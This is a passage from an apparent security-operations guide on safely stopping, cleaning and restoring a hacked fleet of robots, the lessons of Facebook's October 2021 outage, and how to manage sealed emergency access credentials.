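Cutting the power to all the robots at once can injure people, because a humanoid without power can fall on someone, and an arm may drop its load or keep a person pinned. Even an emergency stop can be dangerous on stairs. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* warns that stopping a four-legged robot's motors in mid-step may make it fall. If there is time, staff should clear people away and let a legged robot reach level ground and crouch.

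Losing power also erases a robot's working memory, which may hold the only copy of the attacker's program and a list of the computers it was communicating with. After the robots have stopped safely, a specialist should copy the memory of one or two before anyone switches them off.

The attacker may control the server that normally sends stop commands, so staff need to be able to stop the robots by hand. Four people who each take 30 seconds per robot can stop 40 robots in five minutes. A fleet that is too spread out for this needs a separate stop radio that the main server can't control.

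Turning off the Wi-Fi may not isolate a robot. The lawnmower that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested also had a separate connection through a mobile-phone modem. An attack like the one on Unitree's robots could also spread over Bluetooth between machines parked side by side. Staff should disconnect or shield each radio and keep cleaned robots away from the others.

The owner should copy the logs from the robots, the fleet server and the Wi-Fi equipment, and ask the maker to save its cloud records before they expire. The owner should reinstall the software over a cable, using a signed copy. If the robot can't check signatures, the owner can't be sure that reinstalling removed the attacker's changes, and may have to replace the computer inside or retire the robot.

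Pairing the robots again removes old phones and controllers, including any that the attacker added. The owner should change the Wi-Fi password first, or the robots will reconnect to a network the attacker can still join.

Two robots might then work for a day at low speed in a closed area, followed by ten for three days and finally all 40. Even if nothing goes wrong during the ten robots' 30 robot-days, by the rule of three, faults could still occur on up to one robot-day in ten, or four a day across the full fleet. Staff should therefore keep the lower speed limit for some time after the last robot returns.

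### Locked out at Facebook

Strong access controls can also keep out the people trying to repair a system. On 4 October 2021, Facebook staff doing routine maintenance ran a command meant to measure spare capacity on the network linking the company's data centres. The command disconnected all the data centres. A checking tool should have blocked it, but the tool had a bug.

Facebook (2021) explains that the normal and backup routes for remote access both failed, so it had to send engineers to the data centres. The buildings were hard to enter, and the equipment was hard to modify even on site. Snopes' *What Caused the October 2021 Facebook Outage?* (2021) adds that employees could not get into their offices because their digital badges had stopped working. Bisnow, a property news site, relays a report that the people with physical access did not know how to log in to the systems and fix them.

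The Facebook outage began at about 11:39 a.m. Eastern Time and ended that evening. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, cites news reports that engineers could not get into the data centres at all, but Facebook said only that getting in took extra time.

Facebook concluded that better everyday security was worth a slower recovery from a rare failure. That is a reasonable argument for making equipment hard to modify, but a weaker one for badge readers that stop working when the network does, because door controllers can store a recent list of valid badges and guards can keep a mechanical key in a safe.

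Earlier rehearsals helped with the restart. Power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and restoring everything at once could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. Facebook's engineers knew how to bring services back gradually because they had rehearsed failures of whole regions, though they had never rehearsed losing the entire network between data centres.

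### Sealed backup credentials

To avoid being locked out, an owner can keep an emergency account that doesn't depend on the normal login system. Its security key and PIN belong in separate sealed envelopes, kept in safes that different people can open. Copies belong at both the data centre and head office, in case staff can't travel or open the office door.

The emergency account should be able to repair the network, restore normal logins and open doors. It doesn't need to read model weights, and if it has no permission to do so, someone who steals both envelopes can cause serious disruption but can't use the account to copy the company's most valuable files.

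An untested envelope of emergency credentials may contain an expired certificate or the PIN for a key that has been replaced. Every three months, two authorised people should test one set with the company network and normal login system switched off. A sensible pass mark is to reach the equipment and log in within 15 minutes. If one set in ten fails, having two independent sets reduces the chance of being locked out to 1%, but a problem with a shared certificate could still disable both.

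An emergency account can serve as a back door because it bypasses some of the usual checks. Keeping its key and PIN under seal is poor protection on its own, so every login should also send an alarm to several people, over a connection that works when the main network is down. After each use or test, staff should replace the key and PIN, and someone who wasn't involved should review what was done with the account.

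People usually start misusing the envelope because it is convenient. An engineer who can't get normal approval on a Friday evening opens it, fixes the problem and is thanked. Comparing each use with the list of declared emergencies will reveal this. If the same team keeps opening the envelope for routine work, its normal approvals are probably too slow.
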